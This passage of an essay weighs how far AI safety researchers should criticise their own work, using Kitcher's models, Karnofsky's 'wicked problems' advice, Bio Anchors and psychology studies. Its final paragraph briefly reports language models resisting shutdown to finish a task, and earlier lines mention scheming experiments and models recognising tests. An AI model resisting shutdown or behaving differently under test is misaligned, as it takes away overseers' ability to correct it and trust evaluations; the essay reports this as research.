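Kitcher's argument is a good reason to let an AI safety researcher persist with an unfashionable approach, but a weaker reason to excuse her from criticising it, because his chemists choose between methods and never review each other's work. They do not have to fool themselves, either. A chemist can believe that X-rays are more likely to work and still build models because too few others are doing so. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody finds it. That assumption is in question when Summerfield and colleagues dispute whether an experiment shows scheming or obedience.

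### Stubborn scientists and successful groups

Kitcher's chemists spread out because they wanted a prize. In other models, stubbornness keeps a good idea from being abandoned. In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved that a good method for a lone scientist can be a bad one for a community, and the reverse. Their scientists repeatedly choose among several actions, such as running an experiment to test one of several theories. The outcome of each action is random, and nobody knows its average value. Scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A method counts as successful if the chance of choosing the best action approaches 100% over time.

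Some methods that work for a scientist on her own can fail when she sees other people's results. Suppose that in round n she tries a random action with probability 1/n, and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. The probabilities 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit, so she never stops exploring and ends up favouring the best action. Now suppose she explores less because she can see a colleague's results, and uses 1/n² instead. Those probabilities add up to only about 1.64, so on average she will make fewer than two random choices in her whole career. If the colleague does the same, they can both drop the best action after some bad luck and never return to it.

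A stubborn scientist has the opposite problem. In round n, she takes her favourite action with probability 1/n, and otherwise she does whatever has worked best so far. Alone, she may never try anything but her favourite. But if every action is somebody's favourite, someone will keep going back to the best one, and word of how well it does will spread from her colleagues through the network. She doesn't need to be very stubborn, since over the first 1,000 rounds she would return to her favourite out of loyalty alone about seven times.

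Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved a result less favourable to the second view. If each scientist uses a method that would lead her to the best action whatever her colleagues did, any group of such scientists will find it too. So although a group can sometimes succeed without rigorous individuals, this kind of rigour does it no harm. The theorems also don't guarantee that a group will succeed by a particular date, such as a company's planned release of a model next month.

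Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, simulate confirmation bias in a group of learners, or agents, who choose between two slot-machine arms, one paying out 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent pulls the arm it currently rates higher 1,000 times and shares the results with the agents connected to it. The difference is so small that the worse arm would do better in nearly half of all comparisons between two such batches. A run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to abandon the better arm, and after that nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

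The bias filters what agents learn from each other. On receiving a result, an agent calculates λ, the probability of that result given its current beliefs, and accepts it with probability

λ^t,

where t is the strength of the bias. At t = 0 it accepts everything. In a later chapter, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, give the example of a result with λ = 0.1, which an agent accepts 56% of the time when t = 0.25 and 32% of the time when t = 0.5. Agents always accept their own results.

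The stronger this bias was, the more often groups settled on the better arm. Agents that favoured that arm did not give up on it after a few bad batches, so both arms were tested for longer. Biased groups could also take longer to agree. All the groups without bias reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups had not done so after 30,000. Larger groups, and groups with easier problems, usually found the better arm anyway and gained little from the bias. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found a benefit to groups in a separate model of the same kind of choice.

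The benefit disappeared when Gabriel and O'Connor made the agents reject outright any result they considered too improbable. Groups then split into permanent camps, and when the rejection was strict, fewer agents ended up with the right belief. An author who is hard to persuade may therefore help her field, but only if she can still be persuaded.

Even the moderately biased agents are more honest than many people, because they publish every result, including those that count against the idea they favour. An author with a job at stake might leave a few out, and her critics would then have less to work with than critics in the model have. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their finding applies to real groups. They also mention that funders could instead keep rival ideas alive by paying for work on several of them, so that scientists can respond to evidence without bias. Rich and Liu (2024),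 in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge general scepticism about claims that a real group succeeded because its members were irrational. The models show that stubbornness can help, but that is not enough reason for AI safety researchers to cultivate it.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outsiders lack the context that a finished paper leaves out. Mercier and Sperber observe that each person in a discussion is often best placed to argue for her own solution, because she has information that the others lack. That information may also contain the best objection to her solution. Defenders of the second view can reply that the author should hand over her logs, prompts and failed runs, and let someone else look for flaws. Even professional reviewers depend heavily on this handover, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does when it examines Anthropic's risk reports. But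 the author still has to realise that a hunch she never wrote down is worth mentioning, which requires her to be somewhat critical of her own work.

Finding flaws also earns little credit. In the earlier illustration, where 20% of results are flawed and a check finds half of the flaws, a reviewer will find nothing nine times out of ten. If only discoveries count towards a career, Kitcher's prize-seekers would avoid reviewing and build something of their own. An organisation could pay for each flaw found, as software companies do for security holes, but it would then receive many trivial objections. It could instead pay for the time spent and occasionally plant a known error to check that the reviewer is looking. Either scheme needs someone to fund it, because the ordinary rewards of research don't support this work.

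Reviewers are biased too. Mercier and Sperber cite studies in which reviewers searched harder for flaws in papers whose conclusions they disagreed with. This helps an author who wants to find her mistakes, and she can answer any objections that are unfair. The greater danger is a reviewer who likes the conclusion and approves the paper without looking hard for flaws. A company that chooses its own reviewers can unintentionally pick several like this, so it matters whether at least one reviewer expected the opposite result.

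Finally, authors who expect someone else to check their work may check it less themselves. Mercier notes that people in groups often lose motivation, which is one reason early studies of group performance were disappointing. In the illustration, if the author and an independent reviewer both check the work and find nothing, the chance of a flaw is 6%. If she skips her check because she expects the review, the chance is 11%, no better than if she had checked the work herself and nobody had reviewed it. If the reviewer also assumes she was careful and only skims the paper, the chance stays close to 20%.

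Expecting a challenge can have the opposite effect. According to Mercier and Sperber, people who think they will have to defend an opinion look for arguments in advance, and if they find none they may weaken their claim. In one study, people who had to debate a topic gave better arguments about it afterwards. None of this evidence comes from researchers awaiting a review of a safety argument, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger for them. One precaution that takes little effort is to have the author submit a list of completed checks and their results before the review begins.

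## The view that self-criticism should be limited

Before an author gives a reviewer her list of completed checks, she has to decide that the list is long enough. She could always run another check, and a conscientious researcher may find it hard to stop. People who hold the third view therefore want self-criticism to have a set time, a standard to meet and a point at which it ends.

Part of their case is that repeated checking yields less and less. In the earlier illustration, an author found fewer flawed results with each check, though each check took about as much effort. Before long she would do more good by giving the work to somebody with different blind spots, or by starting on the next problem.

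The rest of the case concerns research with no obvious finishing point. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Holden Karnofsky gives advice on researching questions such as where to donate, or whether AI could make this the most important century in history. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and later helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He calls these questions wicked problems because the goal is vague and keeps changing, and nobody can say how far along the work is. Each contains many smaller questions, any of which could fill several papers. A researcher who tries to settle them all rigorously and on schedule will probably fail, and may make herself miserable. Karnofsky thinks people can bring too much virtue to this kind of work, and he recommends some laziness, impatience and hubris to counter this.

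### An eight-hour check that took weeks

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky tells a story from memory about GiveWell's first year, 2007, and thinks some details are probably wrong. GiveWell had picked its top charity, and he started writing a page to explain what the recommendation meant. He first wrote that GiveWell looked for the single charity that saved the most lives per dollar. But it had not found that charity, and had no idea how to compare its candidates with cancer research, for example.

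He then tried to be completely frank. He wrote that GiveWell had arbitrarily chosen to focus on saving lives in Africa, emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, and picked the one that impressed it most out of 12 finalists. After writing this, he couldn't see why anyone would want to read it.

On his third attempt, he wrote that the top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. He thought this was probably true, but wanted to make sure that none of the 48 charities that had ignored the email had good evidence on its website. He got through six in the first hour, so he expected to finish in eight hours. Then he came to a water charity that cited research on whether wells save lives, and he started reading it. Two weeks later he had covered a third of the list. He gave himself one more week to finish and reached 60%.

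Someone who holds the first view would see any of these checks as good practice. Karnofsky thinks he was working hard to establish points he could have avoided by rewording a sentence.

### Four remedies

His first remedy is to change the claim when it proves hard to defend. "These are the best charities" can become "these are the best charities by the following imperfect criteria". Similarly, if the researcher with the lie detector can't rule out that her probe responds to the instruction to lie, she can claim only that it separates instructed lies from honest answers in her dataset. She could publish that claim today, but it would be much less useful to a company that wanted an alarm.

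The second remedy is to write the question down and move on. GiveWell's reports used to end with a long section of questions for further investigation. One was whether paying for bednets leads a government to spend less on them. Karnofsky would ask a colleague whether to spend another 100 hours on such a question or to add it to the list with a few sentences giving their best guess. Sometimes they chose the 100 hours. He thinks GiveWell got to nearly all the questions over several years.

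Third, Karnofsky tells researchers to interrupt themselves. Most people enjoy being absorbed in a task, but on a wicked problem it may be the wrong task. He recommends keeping an outline of the whole argument, changing it whenever a part fails, and regularly working out when the project will end at its current pace. If the first two of 30 questions took three weeks, the whole set will take 45 weeks. A colleague is the best source of interruptions because she is less attached to the plan. Karnofsky's co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, always wanted to be less thorough, and Karnofsky estimates that he himself ended up three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had originally intended.

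The fourth remedy is for an author who notices how uncertain everything is and concludes that she has nothing to say. Karnofsky suggests that once she has developed her view a little, she should treat its value almost as an axiom. She should explain why she already believes it, and not hunt for evidence to make it look more rigorous. This is the hardest of his remedies to reconcile with the first view, because it sounds like the parental affection that Chamberlin warned about. But Karnofsky wants her to be confident only that she has something useful to say. He expects her to find that her original claim was wrong, and wants the confidence to keep her working when she does.

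He also warns against heroic efforts to catch up. He prefers a little progress on 95% of days to a sprint that leaves the author exhausted and still far from done.

### How many hours a critic would need

An author who accepts these remedies still has to know when the work is good enough. Academic fields have conventions about this, but broad questions that belong to no field do not. Karnofsky proposes asking how hard it would be for a critic to show that the conclusion is well off in a particular direction, or much shakier than the author said. He measures the difficulty in hours and distinguishes three critics:

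- A-hardness is the fewest hours that anyone in the world would need.
- B-hardness is the fewest hours needed by anyone who is reasonably easy to reach, including people who know the subject very well.
- C-hardness is the number of hours a fairly smart but not very informed critic would need, working alone.

He recalls that GiveWell became much more successful once its staff could answer every question in an hour-long session with donors. For each question, they could show that they had thought about it harder than the donor and that a better answer would take perhaps 10 to 100 hours or more. He puts GiveWell's C-hardness at the time at about 10 hours and guesses that its A-hardness later passed 100 hours. A-hardness is a much higher standard because it means that nobody at all could refute the conclusion in less time.

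The lie detector's original claim would do badly on this measure, because anyone who thought of training a classifier on the length and wording of the answers could undermine it in about an hour. The reworded claim would survive that test.

The measure gives the author a stopping point. However, she has to estimate the hours herself, and she can't estimate how long it would take to find a flaw she has never thought of. An organisation could get a better figure by paying a critic for ten hours and seeing what the critic finds.

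Critics and authors may also disagree about whether a criticism has succeeded. Karnofsky says that if a report claims little rigour, the critic often has to show that it is "basically noise". His example is a long argument over Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that forecast when AI might match human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, attacked its whole method. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make.

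### The question Cotra left open

Bio Anchors is also a good test of the first two remedies, because six years of data now show which of its inputs were wrong. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI system and how quickly developers' effective supply of computation was growing. Part of that growth comes from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with less computation. She said she had done very little research on this part and had spent less time on it than on any other.

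*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the report with getting most of the hard parts right. But its forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led the model to project that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Growth by the twelve orders of magnitude in question would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

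Cotra's openness did help. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted her admission and warned, almost in passing, that the estimate relied on a single paper about image classifiers. But her conclusion depended just as much on the answer to a question after she had listed it as open. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, so its range was too narrow given what she had said she didn't know.

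Karnofsky's defence of the report is an example of weakening a claim. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* grants most of the specific weaknesses that people had raised and argues that the method is still useful for setting limits on the date. A wide enough range can still be correct despite a wrong input that would make a single date wrong. An author who leaves questions for later should therefore work out how much a wrong answer to each would change the result, and spend her remaining time on the one that would change it most.

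### Inventing and objecting in separate sessions

Another way to limit self-criticism is to avoid it while coming up with ideas. *Butterfly Ideas*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, compares a new idea to a butterfly that a friend crushes and then holds up as proof that butterflies can't fly. The post recommends saying "this is a butterfly idea" before describing it. Speakers can use the label to ask for encouragement and to assure listeners that helping to explore the idea doesn't commit them to agreeing with it or acting on it. Commenters linked this to the view that creating ideas and criticising them use different mental processes, which interfere with each other.

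A group might spend one session only adding ideas, announce that it is switching, and spend the next only looking for problems. In the following round, it tries to fix the problems it found. Builder/breaker has the same two parts, but someone working alone may switch between them every few minutes and object to an idea before she has finished stating it.

The post's example gives only weak support for protecting ideas. A close friend of the author proposed something that would have required demanding action from her. She started arguing, the friend told her to stop, and they talked it over at length instead. Within a week all her objections had proved correct and they dropped the plan. She still thought the week was worthwhile because she had learned what her friend wanted, but she wouldn't have put in as much effort for someone she knew less well. A researcher can't protect every idea from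 criticism for a week either, but could easily spare an hour.

Nanda similarly recommends separating deciding what to do from doing it. He advises researchers to step back at least once a day, and for longer once a week, to ask whether they are working on the right thing. The rest of the time, they should carry out the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one. He also thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis when they are still exploring. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he tells readers that their standards are probably too high, though he also thinks half of all papers are useless for lack of scepticism. He says different people need different advice. The same researcher's needs can also change, because she can be too critical of her ideas and, a few months later, not critical enough of her results.

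### Embarrassment as a filter

A research community can push its members to criticise their own ideas by making it embarrassing to propose something that fails. People who expect a bad proposal to damage their reputation will look for its flaws before they share it, and experts will waste less time on hopeless schemes.

The objection is that people may stop sharing proposals altogether. They can't predict which flaws others will see, so saying nothing is safest. Suppose 100 researchers have one idea each, and five of the ideas are worth developing. If embarrassment silences half of the researchers, and none of them can tell how good their own idea is, the community will lose two or three of the five. If they could tell good ideas from bad, only the bad ones would be lost. So the argument depends on how well people judge their own work. It also depends on who is easily embarrassed, since those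 who aren't will keep proposing poor ideas.

*Butterfly Ideas* describes this kind of caution in its author. She almost never discusses early ideas in public, where people read with half their attention and respond to a simplified version, so she publishes only the most defensible part of what she thinks. The second view also fails when researchers stay silent, because outsiders can't criticise a proposal they never see. ARC's prizes, by contrast, paid people to share their proposals.

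### Who chooses the stopping point

A serious objection from people who hold the first view is that an author who sets her own limit will tend to set it where she is comfortable. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* that the decision to end a search is open to the same biases as the search itself. He advises suspicion when somebody stops at a pleasant conclusion while plenty of evidence could still be gathered quickly and easily. A researcher who has run three checks on her lie detector and skips the fourth, which would take an hour, should ask whether she would have skipped it if the first three had gone badly.

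An experiment by Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), reported in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, supports him. They showed 84 people televisions and telephones moving along a conveyor belt. Participants had to judge whether they were in a television factory, which occasionally made telephones, or the reverse. They could watch for as long as they liked and earned points for being right. Each participant also gained points for being in one type of factory and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered, so wishful thinking earned them nothing. They still stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they decided they were in the factory they wanted. They misjudged 31% of the unwanted factories and 25% of the wanted ones, and a second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

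In the best-fitting model, people leaned slightly towards the good answer from the start and then gave more weight to evidence in its favour. If that is right, watching for longer would not reliably remove the bias. The effect was modest and came from a game. Safety researchers have more reason than the players to want a particular answer, but also more to lose from a public mistake. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) expects such biases to matter most where direct evidence is scarce, as in alignment theory, and finds that expertise doesn't usually reduce them.

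Both essays also give some support to the third view. Yudkowsky describes the opposite fault, in which people demand more evidence to put off a conclusion they dislike. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, who insisted that nobody had yet shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Herd admits that he put off writing his article because he was afraid of writing it badly.

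One remedy is to choose the stopping point before knowing which answer is comfortable. Physicists do this with blind analysis, which Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, defines as measuring without looking at the answer. A computer alters the data, for instance by adding a secret number to the result, and reveals the true value only when the scientists have nearly finished the analysis. According to Edge's *Blind Analysis*, this guards against the habit Feynman described of checking surprising results harder than expected ones. Stanford News (2015) reports that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt the method.

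The lie-detector researcher could ask a colleague to keep the test answers until she has decided which questions to exclude and which checks to run, so that she sees the accuracy only afterward. This works for measurements but doesn't help much with a written safety argument, whose author knows from the start which conclusion her employer would like.

### An essay and a safety claim

Supporters of the first view also reply that mistakes in a safety claim can be harder to recover from than mistakes in an essay. Karnofsky says that the GiveWell website he struggled over in 2007 was "actually pretty bad", and that a few years later GiveWell had different top charities and almost entirely different methods. He still counts the website as a success because it moved the discussion forward a step. A company that releases a dangerous model because of a faulty safety case may not have time to correct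 it.

His remedies also work less well there. A developer can weaken "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk" to "we found no such risk in two weeks of testing", but the second claim supports only a more cautious decision, perhaps a trial with a few hundred trusted users. If the company releases the model to everyone anyway, the rewording protects only the author. The standard of hours also needs to rise. If 100,000 users each spend six minutes trying to get round a safeguard, that is 10,000 hours in total, and one success may be enough.

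Karnofsky would probably accept much of this. He ends his essay by telling readers to "Be virtuous first!" and warns that the vices he recommends are useless without open-mindedness and self-criticism. He thinks most people who look into important questions publish what they already believed after too little checking, and he would give them very different advice. He is writing for the conscientious minority who punish themselves for missing impossible deadlines.

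The two sides mostly have different kinds of work in mind. People who want to limit self-criticism are thinking of early ideas, forecasts and broad questions, where a mistake wastes some time and readers can argue back. Those who want authors to be their own harshest critics are thinking of results that someone will rely on to release or monitor a model. Their view fits best when the result is finished and an outsider has a full record to examine.

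But work can pass from one group to the other without anybody checking it again. Karnofsky, who was then helping to run a large funder, called Bio Anchors the biggest influence on his AI timelines apart from his trust in other people. A rough forecast can reasonably leave its hardest question for later, but somebody should return to it before anyone spends money based on the forecast.

Even for the same piece of work, the three views would still disagree about several matters of fact:

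- How many of the flaws in their own work can people find, and do effort and expertise help?
- Does imagining that a plan has already failed make people less overconfident about it?
- Does a devil's advocate improve a group's decisions when nobody really holds the opposing view?
- Does finding fault with their own work make people less willing or able to continue it?
- Do the reviewers of AI companies' safety arguments find serious flaws that the authors missed?
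- Can AI critics find enough of the flaws to relieve authors and human reviewers of the job?

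## How well people find flaws in their own work

The three views differ first on how many of the flaws in their own work authors can find. Psychologists have tested this with logic problems and quiz questions, where the experimenter knows the answers and can count the mistakes. New research has no answer key, so the evidence there comes mostly from authors who found a flaw in their own work and admitted it.

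### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. They gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five short logic problems and asked them to choose one of five answers to each and explain their choice. Participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation said to be from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the experimenters told participants they had chosen an answer they had not, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other person's.

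When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Those who hadn't had rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, compared this with what people do while writing an argument. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer as they wrote. Only 23 out of 164 changed their answer, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. When the experimenters later showed participants one of their own arguments as if it were a stranger's, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

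These participants knew enough to see what was wrong with an argument they had written minutes earlier. An author's blind spots may therefore depend partly on her attitude, and be less fixed than in the earlier illustration, where she missed half of all flaws however often she looked. But even when participants thought an argument was a stranger's, they missed about a third of the errors. They also rejected many good arguments, which would be a damaging habit in research.

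The trick made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer, so they had a rival conclusion to defend. Trouche and colleagues expect people to examine arguments most closely when they reject the conclusion. If they are right, an author who pretends that a stranger wrote her paper, but still hopes it is correct, may gain much less than these participants did.

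The people who noticed the trick had also done better on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* mentions a sceptical reading in which some of those who missed it were not paying much attention. Participants earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, and a researcher presumably reads her own paper more carefully.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

If people neglect the case against their own answers, making them write it down should help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The 73 volunteers answered ten questions as usual and gave the probability that each answer was right. For ten more, they first listed in a table every reason they could find for and against both answers, and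 rated each reason's strength.

In the ordinary condition, people were right 62.9% of the time but put the probability that they were right at 72.0% on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the table, they were right 66.9% of the time and gave an average probability of 69.7%, which reduced their overconfidence to 2.8 points.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which part of the exercise mattered. Everyone chose an answer first. One group then wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, which suggests that people had already thought of it and that extra effort doesn't help if it goes into defending the answer. Only writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, meaning how closely people's stated probabilities matched how often they were right.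 The overall gap between the two fell only from 7.4 to 5.2 points, a change small enough to be chance.

People also found it hard to write reasons against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly supporting ones. In the group that wrote one reason for and one against, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. Authors may do something similar when they write a paper's limitations section after they have finished making its case.

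In the first experiment, the stronger people rated their first reason for the chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. The rated strength of their first reason against it had almost no relation to their confidence (−0.02). The exercise made people less sure in general, but they still paid little attention to how good a particular objection was. An author who finds a serious flaw and writes it down may therefore remain as confident as if it were trivial.

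### Considering the opposite

In one experiment in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), students with firm views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Some were told only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Asking this question reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result.

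The lie-detector researcher could ask herself whether she would have looked for mislabelled questions if the probe had scored 55%. If so, she should look for them now.

Later tests of such instructions have had mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. They suggested a value for a used car to car experts, then asked what the car was worth. The suggested value had less effect on experts who first listed arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high past score for a supplier gave it somewhat lower cost ratings if they considered the opposite, but their service ratings barely changed.

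Other tests found no benefit. A 2023 registered report, a study with its methods fixed before data collection, compared considering the opposite with two other remedies. None of them significantly reduced the bias seen in the death-penalty experiment, where people were less fair to evidence they disliked.

Lawyers offer a closer parallel to researchers because they make predictions about work they know well and care about. In *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010), lawyers set a minimum goal for a case and estimated their chance of reaching it. They were overconfident, and experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than the rest. Having some of them give reasons why they might fall short did not improve their calibration.

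In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the file of a real Dutch murder case in which the courts had convicted an innocent man. After giving an initial view, the officers received new evidence that left the man at most seven minutes to commit the crime and flee. Half of them listed how the evidence supported their view, and half listed how it contradicted it. The two groups gave similar ratings of the man's guilt, but the officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove them wrong. The ratings may have been similar because there was little bias to remove, since people in a pilot study had not found the man clearly more suspicious than some unknown culprit.

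The police result is fairly encouraging for researchers, who can usually run another experiment before they have to decide. An instruction that makes them choose better tests could be useful even if it doesn't change their minds straight away. But it would be less useful to someone estimating, the day before a release, how likely the argument in her own safety case is to be sound.

### When looking for more objections backfires

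*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that demanding a long list of objections from oneself can make people more certain. It studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome had been likely all along. In the second experiment, 79 students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed ways the other side could have won. Everyone estimated how likely a victory by one side had been, and those who knew the winner had to answer as if they didn't.

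| What students did | Average probability given |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48% |
| Learned the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the outcome, asked for 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Learned the outcome, asked for 10 alternatives | 68% |

The students asked for ten found the task harder. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could have gone differently in only a few ways. An author who struggles to list ten objections might similarly decide that her argument must be sound. That would be reasonable up to a point, but the students found almost nine alternatives each on average and still became surer.

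It is doubtful whether the effect is real. It is one of many "ease of retrieval" effects, in which people judge partly by how easily examples come to mind. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print mainly positive results. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021), a critic objects that a few tiny samples distorted the correction. His own analysis, which included newer studies, put the average effect at practically zero. He also cites two failed attempts to repeat the original experiment, one with 1,323 people.

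Lawrence Sanna's record is another reason for caution about the war experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, he left the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist reported odd statistical patterns in his work. Journals have retracted eight of his papers, including one on feelings of ease in judgements of the past.

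An author therefore has little reason to fear that a long search for objections will mislead her, and she can avoid any such risk by not setting herself a quota of objections. The volunteers who filled in the table of reasons wrote down as many as they could find, about three per question, and became less overconfident.

### An assumption the plan can't do without

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, has watched AI safety researchers misjudge weaknesses they had already found. His exercise uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by trial and error. Players must instead write out a complete solution before making a move, and give the probability that each step will work.

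Three junior alignment researchers each tried this on a difficult level. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and put the chance that it was true at about 70%. When the plan failed, each picked another assumption they would not normally have believed, gave it about 70% as well, and failed again, then did the same a third time. One of them lowered an estimate to 60%. If the estimates had been right and the attempts independent, all nine plans would have failed about once in 38,000 trials.

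The researchers easily found the weak assumption, since they said aloud that the plan depended on it. But they seem to have raised their estimate of its probability because they needed it to be true. A safety researcher could do the same with an assumption such as "the model will not recognise the test" if her evaluation is worthless without it.

Arnold's exercise is informal evidence. He had no comparison group, and puzzle designers choose levels that defeat the obvious approach. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third gave himself about even odds three times, failed each time, and was surprised by where his mistakes were even though he had expected surprises.

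Practice with feedback can reduce overconfidence, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. Koriat and colleagues describe a training study in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned how well calibrated they were. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback, but they did not improve on tasks with different content. Arnold similarly became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill did not transfer well to predictions about things he cared about.

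### Scientists who stopped believing their own results

The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. They qualified if they had lost faith in the main result because of a problem with the theory or method, and accepted responsibility for that problem. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) contains 13 of these statements. One is by Julia Strand, who had reported that a pulsing circle on a screen made speech less tiring to follow. When a follow-up experiment failed to show the effect, she rechecked her materials and found that a programming mistake had produced the original result.

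Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and only 17% of those (about 24 people) said their loss of confidence was on the public record.

Authors evidently find serious problems in their own work, but readers seldom hear about them. The respondents were volunteers, so the true proportions could be higher or lower. Findings were also classed as doubtful because the respondents had lost confidence in them, and some of those findings may have been correct.

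In AI safety, researchers' failure to disclose doubts about their published work may matter as much as the flaws they miss. A company that builds a monitor based on a published result can't know that the researcher behind it has since stopped trusting it, unless the company asks. A reviewer of a safety case could also ask the researchers behind the few papers the case most depends on.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

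AI safety researchers have also published reassessments of their own work. One instructive example concerns sparse autoencoders, which many people in mechanistic interpretability had hoped would let them identify the concepts a model is using. Each number in a model's activations usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an intention to deceive.

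Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had put a lot of work into autoencoders. It had designed new versions and in 2024 released more than 400 trained autoencoders for other researchers to use. Much of the evidence that they worked was that their features looked meaningful and that they rebuilt the activations fairly accurately, but neither fact establishes that they help with a practical task.

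In March 2025 the team described such a test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Sparse autoencoders should have suited this task, because if a feature really represents harmful intent, a detector built on it should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and keep working when the prompts change.

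The team compared these detectors with a simple linear probe on the raw activations, the same tool as in the lie-detector example. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't even sort the training examples properly. A detector with around 20 features did well on the training data and similar prompts, but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

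The researchers suspected that the autoencoders' training data had too little conversation, so they trained some on chat data. This closed about half of the gap. They concluded that they should make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept the method as one tool among others. They also guessed that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), two of whom were also on the DeepMind team, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using 113 datasets. Some of their first results looked promising, for instance in spotting misleading patterns in the data, but they then found that simpler methods could do about as well.

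In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious hopes for mechanistic interpretability were probably dead, though he still valued it as one of several safeguards. He also described a smaller correction, about reports of models that resisted being shut down. He had wanted to investigate because he thought the danger might be real, while his manager thought the result was boring. A colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they were mostly trying to finish the task they had been given. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared, and Nanda concluded that he had been wrong.

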